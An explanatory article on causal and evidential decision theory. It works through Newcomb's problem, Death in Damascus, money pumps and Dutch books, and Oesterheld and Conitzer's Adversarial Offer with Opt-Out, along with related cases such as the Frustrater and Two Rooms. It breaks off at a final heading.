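# Money Pumps and Adversarial Offers Against Causal Decision Theory

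## What do causal and evidential decision theory recommend, and what is a money pump?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by a probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the act with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ on which probabilities to use. CDT uses the unconditional probability of each state of the world that the agent cannot influence. EDT uses the probability of each such state given that the agent performs the act.

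The two theories agree about most choices. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, and the clearest cases are those in which someone predicts the act in advance and sets the payoffs accordingly. Since about 2014, philosophers and AI researchers have used such predictors to design sales, and sequences of offers, in which an agent that follows CDT loses money it could have kept by declining.

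### Newcomb's problem

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

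| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, so that whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 0.9 probability that she foresaw it. EDT then values the acts like this:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

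Wells gives these figures in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, and on them EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With the same payoffs, EDT would recommend one-boxing at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed because the predictor set them yesterday. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there, before it takes its own choice as evidence. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, as each column of the table shows. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. Philosophers say that one act causally dominates another if it does better in every state that the agent cannot influence, as two-boxing does here.

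The clause about influence rules out arguments like the one made by a student in the encyclopedia entry. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying makes it more likely. CDT does not support his argument, but it does support the parallel one about the boxes, because taking a box has no effect on what somebody put in it the day before.

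Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set the two theories in a common form that makes the disagreement easy to see. Write K for a full description of everything outside the agent's causal influence, and u(A, K) for how good it is, on average, to do A when K is the case. (The average covers whatever the act can still affect.) Then the value of an act A is

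EDT: V(A) = Σₖ Pr(K | A) · u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σₖ Pr(K) · u(A, K)

EDT and CDT calculate expected utility in the same way except for the weight on K. EDT uses the probability of K conditional on the act, and CDT uses the unconditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, K specifies whether the million is in the box. EDT gives the million a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if the agent takes both, while CDT uses the same probability p for both acts.

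Isaacs and Levinstein allow that both weightings can look odd. EDT's seems strange because it lets an act change one's estimate of something the act cannot affect. But an agent who wants to know how well it will do if it performs A has good reason to consider only worlds where it does, and Pr(K | A) is how likely K is in those worlds. David Lewis, whose *Causal decision theory* (1981) gave one of the standard versions of CDT, complained that EDT amounts to managing the news, because it favours acts for what they reveal as well as for what they do.

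EDT and CDT can disagree even when no one has uncanny powers. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the twin is cooperating too, but has no effect on what the twin does. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends refusing.

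*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) proposes replacing both causal and evidential decision theory with a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT). FDT recommends whichever output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results, counting its effects wherever anyone runs or models that procedure.

### Death in Damascus and decision instability

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice doesn't change as the agent becomes more confident about what it will do. An agent that becomes surer it will take both boxes also becomes surer that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still looks $1,000 better, so it has no reason to reconsider. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) makes this point in passing. The paper is mainly about a case where CDT's advice does change with the agent's confidence, and most of the schemes for taking money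 from CDT agents are based on that case.

The case is an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, because the appointment was always in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book that he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. What should the man do if he knows how the book works?

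Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives survival a utility of 100 and death a utility of 0. The man cannot alter the book, so for CDT the value of staying in Damascus is 100 times his probability that the book lists Aleppo, and the value of fleeing is 100 times his probability that it lists Damascus. Suppose Death's look of surprise makes him 70% confident that the book lists Aleppo. Staying is then worth 70 and fleeing 30, so he leans towards staying. But that leaning is evidence that the book lists Damascus. If it lowers his confidence in Aleppo to 20%, staying is worth 20 and fleeing 80. He now leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, which is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so the value of staying rises again and the value of fleeing falls.

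This is called decision instability because leaning towards an option gives the agent reason to prefer another. EDT avoids the problem because its weights already include what each choice would reveal. If the man takes the book to be infallible, he expects to die in either city, so EDT assigns both a value of 0 and favours neither.

Defenders of CDT reply that the man can keep deliberating, feeding each shift of inclination back into his beliefs, until nothing changes. Given mild assumptions about how he revises those beliefs, he ends up assigning a 50% probability to going to each city. Both options then have a causal expected utility of 50, and he may pick either. Armendt considers the back-and-forth an interesting feature of rational deliberation and not a problem for CDT, because an evaluation should use all of the agent's current beliefs, including beliefs about what the agent is about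 to do.

That may be a fair account of how to deliberate, but it has an odd result. At the resting point the man values either journey at 50, even though he knows that once he has chosen he will expect to die. Solomon accepts that the man will regret whatever he does, and thinks indifference is the right attitude when all the options are bad.

### Money pumps, Dutch books and two kinds of loss

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has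 the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

The example is usually taken to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. As it stands, it is weak, because a candidate who foresaw the whole scheme would escape it. He would realize that after the second swap he would certainly pay for the third, so the second swap leads back to the original contract minus the fees. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he stops after one swap, with a job he prefers to his original one. Gustafsson therefore requires that in a good money-pump argument the agent knows the full set-up in advance and the exploiter does not rely on information that the agent lacks, since losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality.

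Gustafsson then changes the pump so that foresight does not help. Suppose the dean first offers to let the candidate pay a small fee to keep the full professorship for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, he will choose between the assistant post and the full professorship he already has. At that last step he would choose the assistant post. Knowing this, he would accept the associate post one step earlier. He therefore pays the fee now, because he prefers the full professorship, even minus the fee, to the associate post. He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing the first two offers and then choosing it over the assistant post. The fee protects him only from his own later choices, as will also happen in the case against CDT.

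A Dutch book is the betting equivalent of a money pump. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. He pays $0.51 for a $1 bet on each side, so he spends $1.02 and collects $1 whether or not the statement is true.

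In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets or offers come at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three wagers, the last of which the parties cannot make at the same time as the others. In one possible outcome, the agent gains $0.08 on the first wager and $0.50 on the second but loses $0.60 on the third, for a net loss of $0.02. The other outcomes have different gains and losses but the same net loss.

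Losing two cents however things turn out is a sure loss, meaning a loss in every outcome the agent considers possible, given what it does. The definition includes "given what it does" because an agent with incoherent beliefs can avoid the loss by declining to bet. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the Dutch Book theorem establishes only that the agent loses if the parties actually place and settle the bets.

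An expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes, some of which may be gains. Wells describes a box that holds either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it with no added benefit. Someone who pays gains $3,000 half the time and loses $7,000 the other half, for an expected loss of $2,000. CDT and EDT both give that figure, because paying for the box is no evidence about how the coin fell. When a predictor has filled the boxes, the two theories can differ on whether a purchase has an expected loss.

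### Why Newcomb's problem is not a money pump

At 90% accuracy, CDT agents average $101,000 from Newcomb's problem and EDT agents average $900,000. Evidentialists have long used this difference to argue against CDT, in what is known as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. But although CDT agents earn less than EDT agents, they don't lose money. A two-boxer gains at least $1,000 and would have gained nothing by walking away, so it makes no trade that it would have done better to refuse.

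Charging for admission does not change this. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that a CDT agent may well realise that the opaque box will be empty, and then it will not pay more than $1,000 to play. That limit assumes a predictor who is almost never wrong. With a 90% accurate predictor, an agent that knows it will two-box expects to win $101,000 and would pay up to that amount. If the ticket costs $100,000, the agent has a 90% chance of losing $99,000 and a 10% chance of gaining $901,000, for an average gain of $1,000. EDT puts the same value on buying the ticket and then taking both boxes, so the organiser has not found a price at which the agent accepts a losing deal.

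Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for something stricter, which they call voluntary loss, where the agent loses money even though it could have walked away and lost nothing. They have good reason not to rely on who ends up richest. No theory could come out richest in every problem, because for any decision theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following a different one. Missing out on that payment is not a voluntary loss, since the agent does not hand over money it was free to keep.

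They also have a practical reason. The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives money away, so it is hard to see why anyone would stage it. A causal decision theorist could grant that one-boxing is right and still not care much, since the mistake would cost almost nothing over a lifetime. If there is a version in which the agent pays the other party, the other party has a motive to seek out CDT agents. This reason won't matter to people who think a theory of rational choice has to get every possible case right, however rare, but Newcomb's problem was already relevant to them.

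Death in Damascus is not a money pump either, because the man has no safe option to pass up. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, though, a CDT agent values each option at 50 once its deliberation settles, even though a moment later it will judge whichever one it takes to be worth close to nothing. A seller who filled boxes by predicting the buyer's choice, as Death fills his appointment book, could set a price between those two values. For the loss to be voluntary, the buyer would have to be free to keep his money, and CDT would still have to recommend the purchase.

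## How does the adversarial offer get a causal decision theorist to buy at a loss?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer is a sale that meets both conditions. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer knows these rules but not her prediction. He cares only about money and values a gamble at its average payout. He has no coin or other random device whose result she cannot foresee.

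| The seller predicted that he would | B1 holds | B2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | $0 | $3 |
| buy B2 | $3 | $0 |
| buy neither | $3 | $3 |

Filling both boxes when she expects no sale costs her nothing if she is right, because she keeps them.

Suppose he buys a box. There is a 75% probability that she foresaw this and left that box empty, and a 25% probability that it holds $3. Her average gain per sale is therefore

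$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

Over a thousand sales, the seller would take in $1,000 and pay out about $750. Together the buyers would lose about $250, although any of them could have kept his dollar by not buying.

The seller can profit without knowing what is in the boxes. If her profit depended on that knowledge, the offer would break Gustafsson's rule that an exploiter may not rely on information the agent lacks. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's slightly modified set-up, an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows as much about the contents as the buyer does, and she still makes $0.25 a sale.

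The seller's 75% accuracy has to hold for each choice separately. Suppose half the customers buy B1 and half buy B2, and the seller foresees 95% of the B1 sales but only 55% of the B2 sales. She is right 75% of the time overall and still makes an average of $0.25 per sale. But B2 holds money in 45% of the cases where someone buys it, so it contains $1.35 on average, and both CDT and EDT would recommend paying $1 for it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the corresponding conditions for Newcomb's problem. He assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, and requires that nothing a participant knows, including how his own deliberation is going, changes his estimate of the predictor's accuracy given his choice. The adversarial offer needs the same conditions, because a buyer with good reason to think he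 is unusually hard to predict might be right to buy.

### Why CDT recommends buying

For CDT, what counts is the buyer's unconditional probability that the box holds money, so the value of buying B1 is

P(money in B1) × $3 − $1,

and likewise for B2. The buyer might hold all sorts of beliefs about what the seller predicted. The argument has to work for every one of them, and it does:

1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy B1, buy B2, or buy neither. They add up to 1.
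2. B1 holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so P(money in B1) = p₂ + p₀. In the same way, P(money in B2) = p₁ + p₀.
3. The sum of those two probabilities is p₁ + p₂ + 2p₀, which equals 1 + p₀ and so is at least 1.
4. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be less than 1/2. So he must think at least one of the boxes is 50% likely or more to hold money.
5. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. CDT therefore values buying it at $0.50 or more, and values walking away at $0.

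The minimum of $0.50 applies when the buyer is sure that the seller predicted a sale and thinks she was equally likely to have predicted either box. Under any other belief, he expects to gain more than $0.50 from at least one box. For example, if he is 90% confident that she predicted B1, he expects to gain at least 0.9 × $3 − $1 = $1.70 by buying B2.

The proof doesn't use the seller's accuracy. Even if the buyer is fully convinced that she is right 75% of the time, or 99%, CDT will still value buying at least one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. Her accuracy determines how likely a box is to be empty *if he buys it*, and CDT doesn't use that conditional probability to value the purchase.

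### What the buyer thinks after paying

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof works whichever mistakes the seller makes, but exact values depend on them. We assume from here on that her wrong predictions are split evenly between the other two choices. If the buyer chooses B1, there is a 75% chance that she predicted B1, a 12.5% chance that she predicted B2 and a 12.5% chance that she predicted no sale. For example, the buyer could be a computer program that the seller has a copy of. She runs the copy and tosses two coins. If at least one lands heads, she uses the program's output as her prediction. If both land tails, she tosses a third coin to choose between the other two options.

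| If the buyer | B1 holds $3 with probability | B2 holds $3 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| buys B1 | 25% | 87.5% |
| buys B2 | 87.5% | 25% |
| buys neither | 87.5% | 87.5% |

What CDT makes of a box now depends on how likely the buyer thinks he is to buy it. Call that probability q. His unconditional probability that the box holds money is 0.25q + 0.875(1 − q), and the CDT value of buying it works out at

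$1.625 − $1.875q.

A buyer who is certain to buy a box and equally likely to choose either has q = 0.5 for each, and he values either purchase at about $0.69. A buyer who is sure he will walk away has q = 0 for both, and he thinks he is passing up a profit of about $1.63. A buyer who has just paid $1 for B1 has q = 1 for that box, and he values the deal at −$0.25, which is the loss the seller expects him to make.

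The buyer and seller disagree only until he pays. Once he knows which box he has bought, he agrees with her that she probably predicted his choice, so the box is 75% likely to be empty and is worth $0.75. He also thinks the other box is worth about $2.63 and wishes he had bought that one. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT buyer knows before he buys that he will regret it, whichever box he picks. Death in Damascus has the same instability, but here the buyer could also have declined both boxes at no cost.

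Some causal decision theorists think the instability shows that CDT does not recommend buying. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer evaluate the boxes with the probabilities he held before he began to deliberate. In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice. B1 fails that test because buying it has negative expected value once q exceeds about 87%, and B2 fails for the same reason. Walking away also fails, since a buyer who is sure of walking away expects to profit from buying either box. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided, and that the buyer will make a profit if the seller cannot foresee how this indecision ends.

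Schwarz's objection does not refute the five-step proof. At every moment of the deliberation, some box has a CDT value of at least $0.50. Schwarz denies that the buyer may act on that value when doing so would change it. CDT as usually stated has no such restriction, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's result holds for it. With the restriction, the buyer has no choice he can settle on, and whether he then keeps his money depends on how well the seller can predict someone in that state.

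### How accurate the seller has to be

With a $3 prize and a $1 price, the seller breaks even if she predicts correctly two-thirds of the time, because she then pays out $3 on an average of one sale in three. A seller who is right 60% of the time would lose an average of $0.20 per sale, but she can avoid the loss by putting less money in the boxes.

If the seller's accuracy is 1/2 + e and the prize is X dollars, she profits on average when (1/2 − e) × X is less than $1, which means a prize below $2/(1 − 2e). The buyer still thinks some box is at least 50% likely to hold the prize, so CDT recommends buying whenever X/2 is more than $1, which means a prize above $2. Therefore, whenever e is greater than zero, she can choose a prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) that gets him to buy and still gives her a profit.

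At 60% accuracy, e is 0.1 and the upper limit on the prize is $2.50. If the seller picks a prize of $2.25, she gains $1 − 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.10 per sale on average. A buyer who follows CDT still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.25 − $1 = $0.125 from buying one of the boxes.

| Accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Seller's average gain | Least that CDT values the better box at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
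| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.25 | $0.10 | $0.125 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Fifty per cent is also the accuracy she would achieve by guessing, since she knows that a CDT buyer will take one of the two boxes and could toss a coin to decide which one to leave empty. Any information about him that lets her predict better than the coin can earn her money, though perhaps not much. Her profit is largest when the prize is barely above $2. If her accuracy is 1/2 + e, she then makes about 2e dollars per sale, or two cents at 51% accuracy. A seller with 75% accuracy could make almost $0.50 per sale. The $3 prize in the original example halves that profit, but it makes CDT favour buying by a comfortable margin.

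### Why EDT declines

Given that the buyer buys a box, the probability that it holds money is 25%. EDT therefore values either purchase at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and recommends declining. This value is always the negative of the seller's expected profit, so an EDT buyer accepts only when the seller would lose money on average. At 60% accuracy and a $3 prize, for example, the buyer would accept and the seller would lose an average of $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that, as far as they understand the other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, those theories also recommend declining.

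A causal decision theorist can find it odd that an EDT buyer walks away while thinking that each box is 87.5% likely to hold $3 and that he could have bought either for $1. The EDT buyer would agree that if he had bought one, with the contents unchanged, he would probably have come out $2 ahead. He doesn't act on that thought because acting on it means buying, and people who buy usually find the box empty.

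In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists have a good reply to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument: they made the best of the boxes they were given, and one-boxers got more only because the predictor had left them more. That reply doesn't work for the adversarial offer. Three times out of four, a CDT buyer pays $1 for an empty box when he could have gained $2 by buying the other one or kept his dollar by buying neither. He does face a worse selection than the EDT buyer, who usually turns down two full boxes, but he also picks the worst of his own three options.

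### The same bet in rock-paper-scissors

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the adversarial offer has the structure of rock-paper-scissors. It doesn't depend on boxes or on a prediction made the day before, and a reader of their paper worked out a version that someone might really meet. An acquaintance offers to play you at rock-paper-scissors. You get $6 if you win, pay $5 if you lose, and pay nothing if you draw. You know from long experience that this person beats you 40% of the time and loses to you 30% of the time. You can play rock, paper or scissors, or decline.

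On your record, a game is worth 0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20, so EDT declines. For CDT, let r, p and s be your probabilities that your opponent is about to play rock, paper or scissors. Your own move has no influence on theirs, so the three moves have these values:

- Rock: 6s − 5p
- Paper: 6r − 5s
- Scissors: 6p − 5r

The three values add up to r + p + s, which is 1, so at least one move must be worth a third of a dollar or more, and CDT recommends playing it. This is the two-box argument with three options instead of two. Even if you have played for years and lost an average of $0.20 a game, CDT will still assign some move a value of at least a third of a dollar before each new game.

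The example makes the problem seem less like science fiction, because many people have a friend who is slightly better than they are at a guessing game, and most would turn down the bet without consulting a theory. It also makes it easier to see the obvious remedy, which is to choose at random. A player who could do that would win, lose and draw a third of the time each and make $0.33 a game on average, so the loss depends on the player having habits that the opponent can detect.

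### Where the idea came from

Several people came up with cases like this at about the same time. Arif Ahmed had come close in 2014 with a variation on Death in Damascus, which the blog post *Dicing with death* summarises. The man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide which city he goes to, and Death cannot predict the coin. Paying would cut his risk of dying from near certainty to one half. But if he is undecided, CDT already gives him an even chance of survival in either city, so on its calculation the coin isn't worth the fee. He refuses a cheap and valuable service, whereas the buyer in the adversarial offer accepts a worthless one. Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* has a similar result with boxes, in which a causal decision theorist turns down a free $1,000 even though she can foresee that refusing will leave her $1,000 poorer.

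The most similar published case is the Frustrater, from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other, and if he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer proves that CDT never recommends the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so their CDT values add up to $100 and at least one is worth $50 or more. But if the Frustrater is reliable, whichever box the agent takes will be empty.

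Subtracting $40 from every outcome turns this case into something very close to the adversarial offer. Taking the envelope becomes walking away, and taking a box becomes buying it for $40. Oesterheld and Conitzer added a seller who profits from the agent's mistake.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they say that an ideally rational agent must take the envelope. So one can think that CDT goes wrong in cases like these without accepting EDT or one-boxing. However, Spencer admits that the Frustrater has not convinced some philosophers, including James Joyce, one of CDT's leading defenders.

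Abram Demski had posted a version by January 2019 on the internet forums where AI researchers discuss decision theory. His *Dutch-Booking CDT* lets the man in Damascus place a side bet as he chooses his city. He gives up 1 unit of utility to place the bet and gets 3 if he survives. CDT gives him a 50% chance of surviving at that point, so it values the bet at +0.5, but once he has chosen, he will expect to lose. These amounts happen to match the one dollar and three dollars in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version. Demski's post mentions that Oesterheld was already working on similar ideas, and it adds a further trade that makes the loss certain.

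Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, posted an almost identical case with repeated play a year later, in January 2020. A player may choose "zero", "one" or "leave", and a predictor called Omega forecasts the choice. If the player picks the number Omega predicted, the player loses 1 unit of utility and the game starts again. If the player picks a number Omega didn't predict, the player gains 3 and the game ends. Whatever the player believes about the forecast, one of the two numbers has at least a 50% chance of differing from it, so CDT values another round at no less than 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and never recommends leaving.

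The player's average loss depends on Omega's accuracy. If Omega is right with probability a in each round, the player loses a/(1 − a) rounds on average before winning one. At 75% accuracy, that is three losses of 1 followed by a gain of 3, so the player breaks even on average. (The gain of 3 is on top of getting the stake back, so it matches a $4 prize in the adversarial offer, which is the upper limit for a seller who is right 75% of the time.) The player ends up 6 units down on average at 90% accuracy and 96 down at 99%, and against a perfect predictor the game never ends.

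It seems too strong to say, as Armstrong did, that a CDT agent can never learn that Omega is good at predicting it. After a thousand losing rounds, the agent may well conclude that Omega's forecast matches its choice almost every time, whichever number it picks. But when it chooses, it considers only how likely Omega is to have said "zero" or "one" this time, and one of those probabilities is always at least a half. A long losing streak might make the agent suspect that Omega is cheating by changing the forecast after hearing the answer. If it came to believe this, it would leave at once, because its choice would then have a causal effect on whether it lost.

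## Why would a causal decision theorist pay to avoid the offer?

The adversarial offer costs a CDT buyer $0.25 on average, but one buyer in four finds $3 in his box and comes out $2 ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a version in which the buyer loses whatever happens. A perfect predictor would guarantee this, because every box the buyer chose would be empty. Their seller is right only 75% of the time, so they added a second offer to guarantee the loss.

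Once the buyer has paid $1 for a box, he thinks it is worth only $0.75 and would like his dollar back. Suppose the seller then offers him a refund for a $0.10 fee. He prefers a certain loss of $0.10 to an average loss of $0.25, so he returns the box and ends up $0.10 poorer.

This works only if the refund comes as a surprise, and Oesterheld and Conitzer require the buyer to know all the rules from the start. A buyer who knows about the refund also knows he will return any box he buys. Buying would therefore cost him $0.10 whatever the boxes hold, and declining would cost him nothing, so CDT recommends declining. The refund thus prevents his original mistake instead of completing a Dutch book.

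### The offer on Monday

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra offer before the sale, in a case they call Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to be offered the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

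CDT recommends paying on Monday, even though the buyer would keep all his money if he refused to pay and then declined both boxes on Tuesday. The buyer knows that he follows CDT and will therefore buy a box if the sale goes ahead, though he may not yet know which one. He also knows that whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3. He therefore expects the sale to cost him $0.25, which is more than the $0.20 he would pay to avoid it.

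The result is a diachronic Dutch book, in which the buyer loses $0.20 no matter how the seller filled the boxes. The seller's predictions don't need to be more accurate than in the original scheme, because the fee only has to be smaller than the loss the buyer expects on Tuesday. A seller who predicts correctly 60% of the time and uses a $2.25 prize could charge any fee under ten cents.

Paying $0.20 on Monday to opt out is a good deal for a buyer who would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, because he would lose $0.25 on average on the purchase. If the seller expects him to buy a box, she therefore hopes that he will refuse to opt out. Schwarz denies that CDT supports buying a box, but agrees that paying $0.20 seems fine for someone who knows he is inclined to buy one. A buyer who wrongly expected not to buy a box would refuse to opt out, then buy one anyway and lose $0.05 more on average.

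### Why the valuation changes overnight

On Monday the buyer values the coming sale at −$0.25, but on Tuesday he values at least one of the purchases at $0.50 or more. He may have learned nothing in between, and the seller had already made the prediction by Monday.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and the seller's wrong predictions are again split evenly between the other two choices. On Monday, CDT takes each thing the seller might have predicted, works out how he is likely to fare on Tuesday if she did predict it, and weights the results by their probabilities:

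| The seller predicted that he would | Probability | What he will probably do | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | 43.75% | buy B1 (6 times in 7), otherwise B2 | −$0.57 |
| buy B2 | 43.75% | buy B2 (6 times in 7), otherwise B1 | −$0.57 |
| buy neither | 12.5% | buy a box that holds $3 | +$2.00 |

The weighted average is −$0.25. On Tuesday, he follows CDT and uses the same three probabilities, but now calculates what he would gain or lose in each row if he bought B1. In the second row he would gain $2, because B1 is full whenever she predicted B2. He weights that gain by the row's full 43.75% probability, although he would hardly ever buy B1 when she has predicted B2. Together with the third row, this gives B1 a 56.25% chance of holding $3, so he values buying it at about $0.69. The same is true of B2.

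As Solomon points out, CDT values an act differently when it is a present option than when it is something the agent may do later. CDT treats a later act as an uncertain feature of the world, like tomorrow's weather, so the agent considers everything that the act would be evidence of. The agent sets that evidence aside only when evaluating present options.

A causal decision theorist can defend paying to avoid the offer. On Monday the buyer has no control over which box he will buy on Tuesday, and under CDT he should hold fixed, or simply forecast, whatever he cannot control. Oesterheld and Conitzer also grant that a change of mind over time need not discredit a theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has not yet examined the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment will cause her to put the million in the box. After she has examined the agent, CDT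 recommends two-boxing. Most decision theorists do not hold this change against CDT, since the agent can no longer influence what is in the box.

But the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and he could not affect it on either day. The only change is that he forecasts his choice on Monday and makes it on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes the inconsistency much harder to excuse than the one in Newcomb's problem. The comparison supports them, because the Newcomb agent pays for a commitment that gets it a million dollars, while the buyer pays to avoid an offer he was free to decline.

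The fault seems to lie with Tuesday's choice rather than Monday's, because anyone who foresees a CDT purchase on Tuesday has a reason to pay on Monday, whatever theory he follows that day. A buyer who follows EDT on Monday but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25 on average if he refuses to pay, so he pays too. If he instead followed CDT on Monday and EDT on Tuesday, he would expect to decline the boxes and would keep his $0.20.

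### The Frustrater and Two Rooms

Spencer reached a similar result using the Frustrater, the case in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. These are the payoffs in dollars:

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The boxes hold $100 between them in every column, which is why CDT never recommends the envelope. (The agent can't improve matters by tossing a coin. Spencer and Wells assume that it has no coin, or that the Frustrater detects coin-tossers and punishes them severely.)

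Spencer then adds an earlier choice. In Two Rooms, an agent must enter either Room 1, where it gets $35, or Room 2, where it faces the Frustrater. The Frustrater has already predicted which of the three options the agent would take in Room 2 and set out the money accordingly. The agent could get $40 by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope. But if it knows it follows CDT, it knows it won't take the envelope, so it has to work out what it would get from the boxes.

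If the Frustrater is almost perfectly reliable, the agent is nearly certain that one box holds $100 and that it will take the other one. Entering Room 2 is then worth about $0. Spencer also works through a case with less reliable prediction, in which the agent has a 20% chance of picking the full box when only one is full:

- Box A holds $100 (probability 0.4). The agent takes A 20% of the time, for an average of $20.
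- Box B holds $100 (probability 0.4). The agent takes B 20% of the time, for an average of $20.
- Each box holds $50 (probability 0.2). The agent gets $50 whichever it takes.

The total is 0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, which is still less than $35, so CDT recommends Room 1. If the agent were in Room 2 with the same beliefs about the boxes, CDT would value each box at $50.

Two Rooms has the same structure as the opt-out case. If we again subtract $40 from every outcome, the Frustrater becomes a sale and Room 1 becomes a $5 fee to avoid the sale. The agent would pay up to $14 in the case with less reliable prediction. Against an almost perfect predictor it would pay nearly $40, so it would take a dollar in Room 1 over entering a room where it could pick up an envelope containing $40.

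Spencer and Wells had noticed something similar about the Frustrater itself. CDT recommends taking the $40 envelope if the agent must take it or give it up before choosing between the boxes, but not if the agent chooses among the envelope and the boxes all at once.

They also suggest an everyday case. A commuter can get home by highway A, highway B or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which today. Commuters tend to think alike, so whichever highway she picks will probably be the busy one. With those times, CDT could well recommend the ferry. But if the ferry took 60 minutes, the clear highway 30 and the busy one 80, the highways would average 55 minutes, so CDT would always favour one of them over the ferry.

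If she ends up on the busy highway nine times out of ten, her drive takes 75 minutes on average. If there is also a bus from her office that takes 65 minutes, she should take it according to CDT, because she knows that she will end up on a highway if she sets off by car. The bus gets her home five minutes later than driving to the ferry would have.

### The Guaranteed Principle

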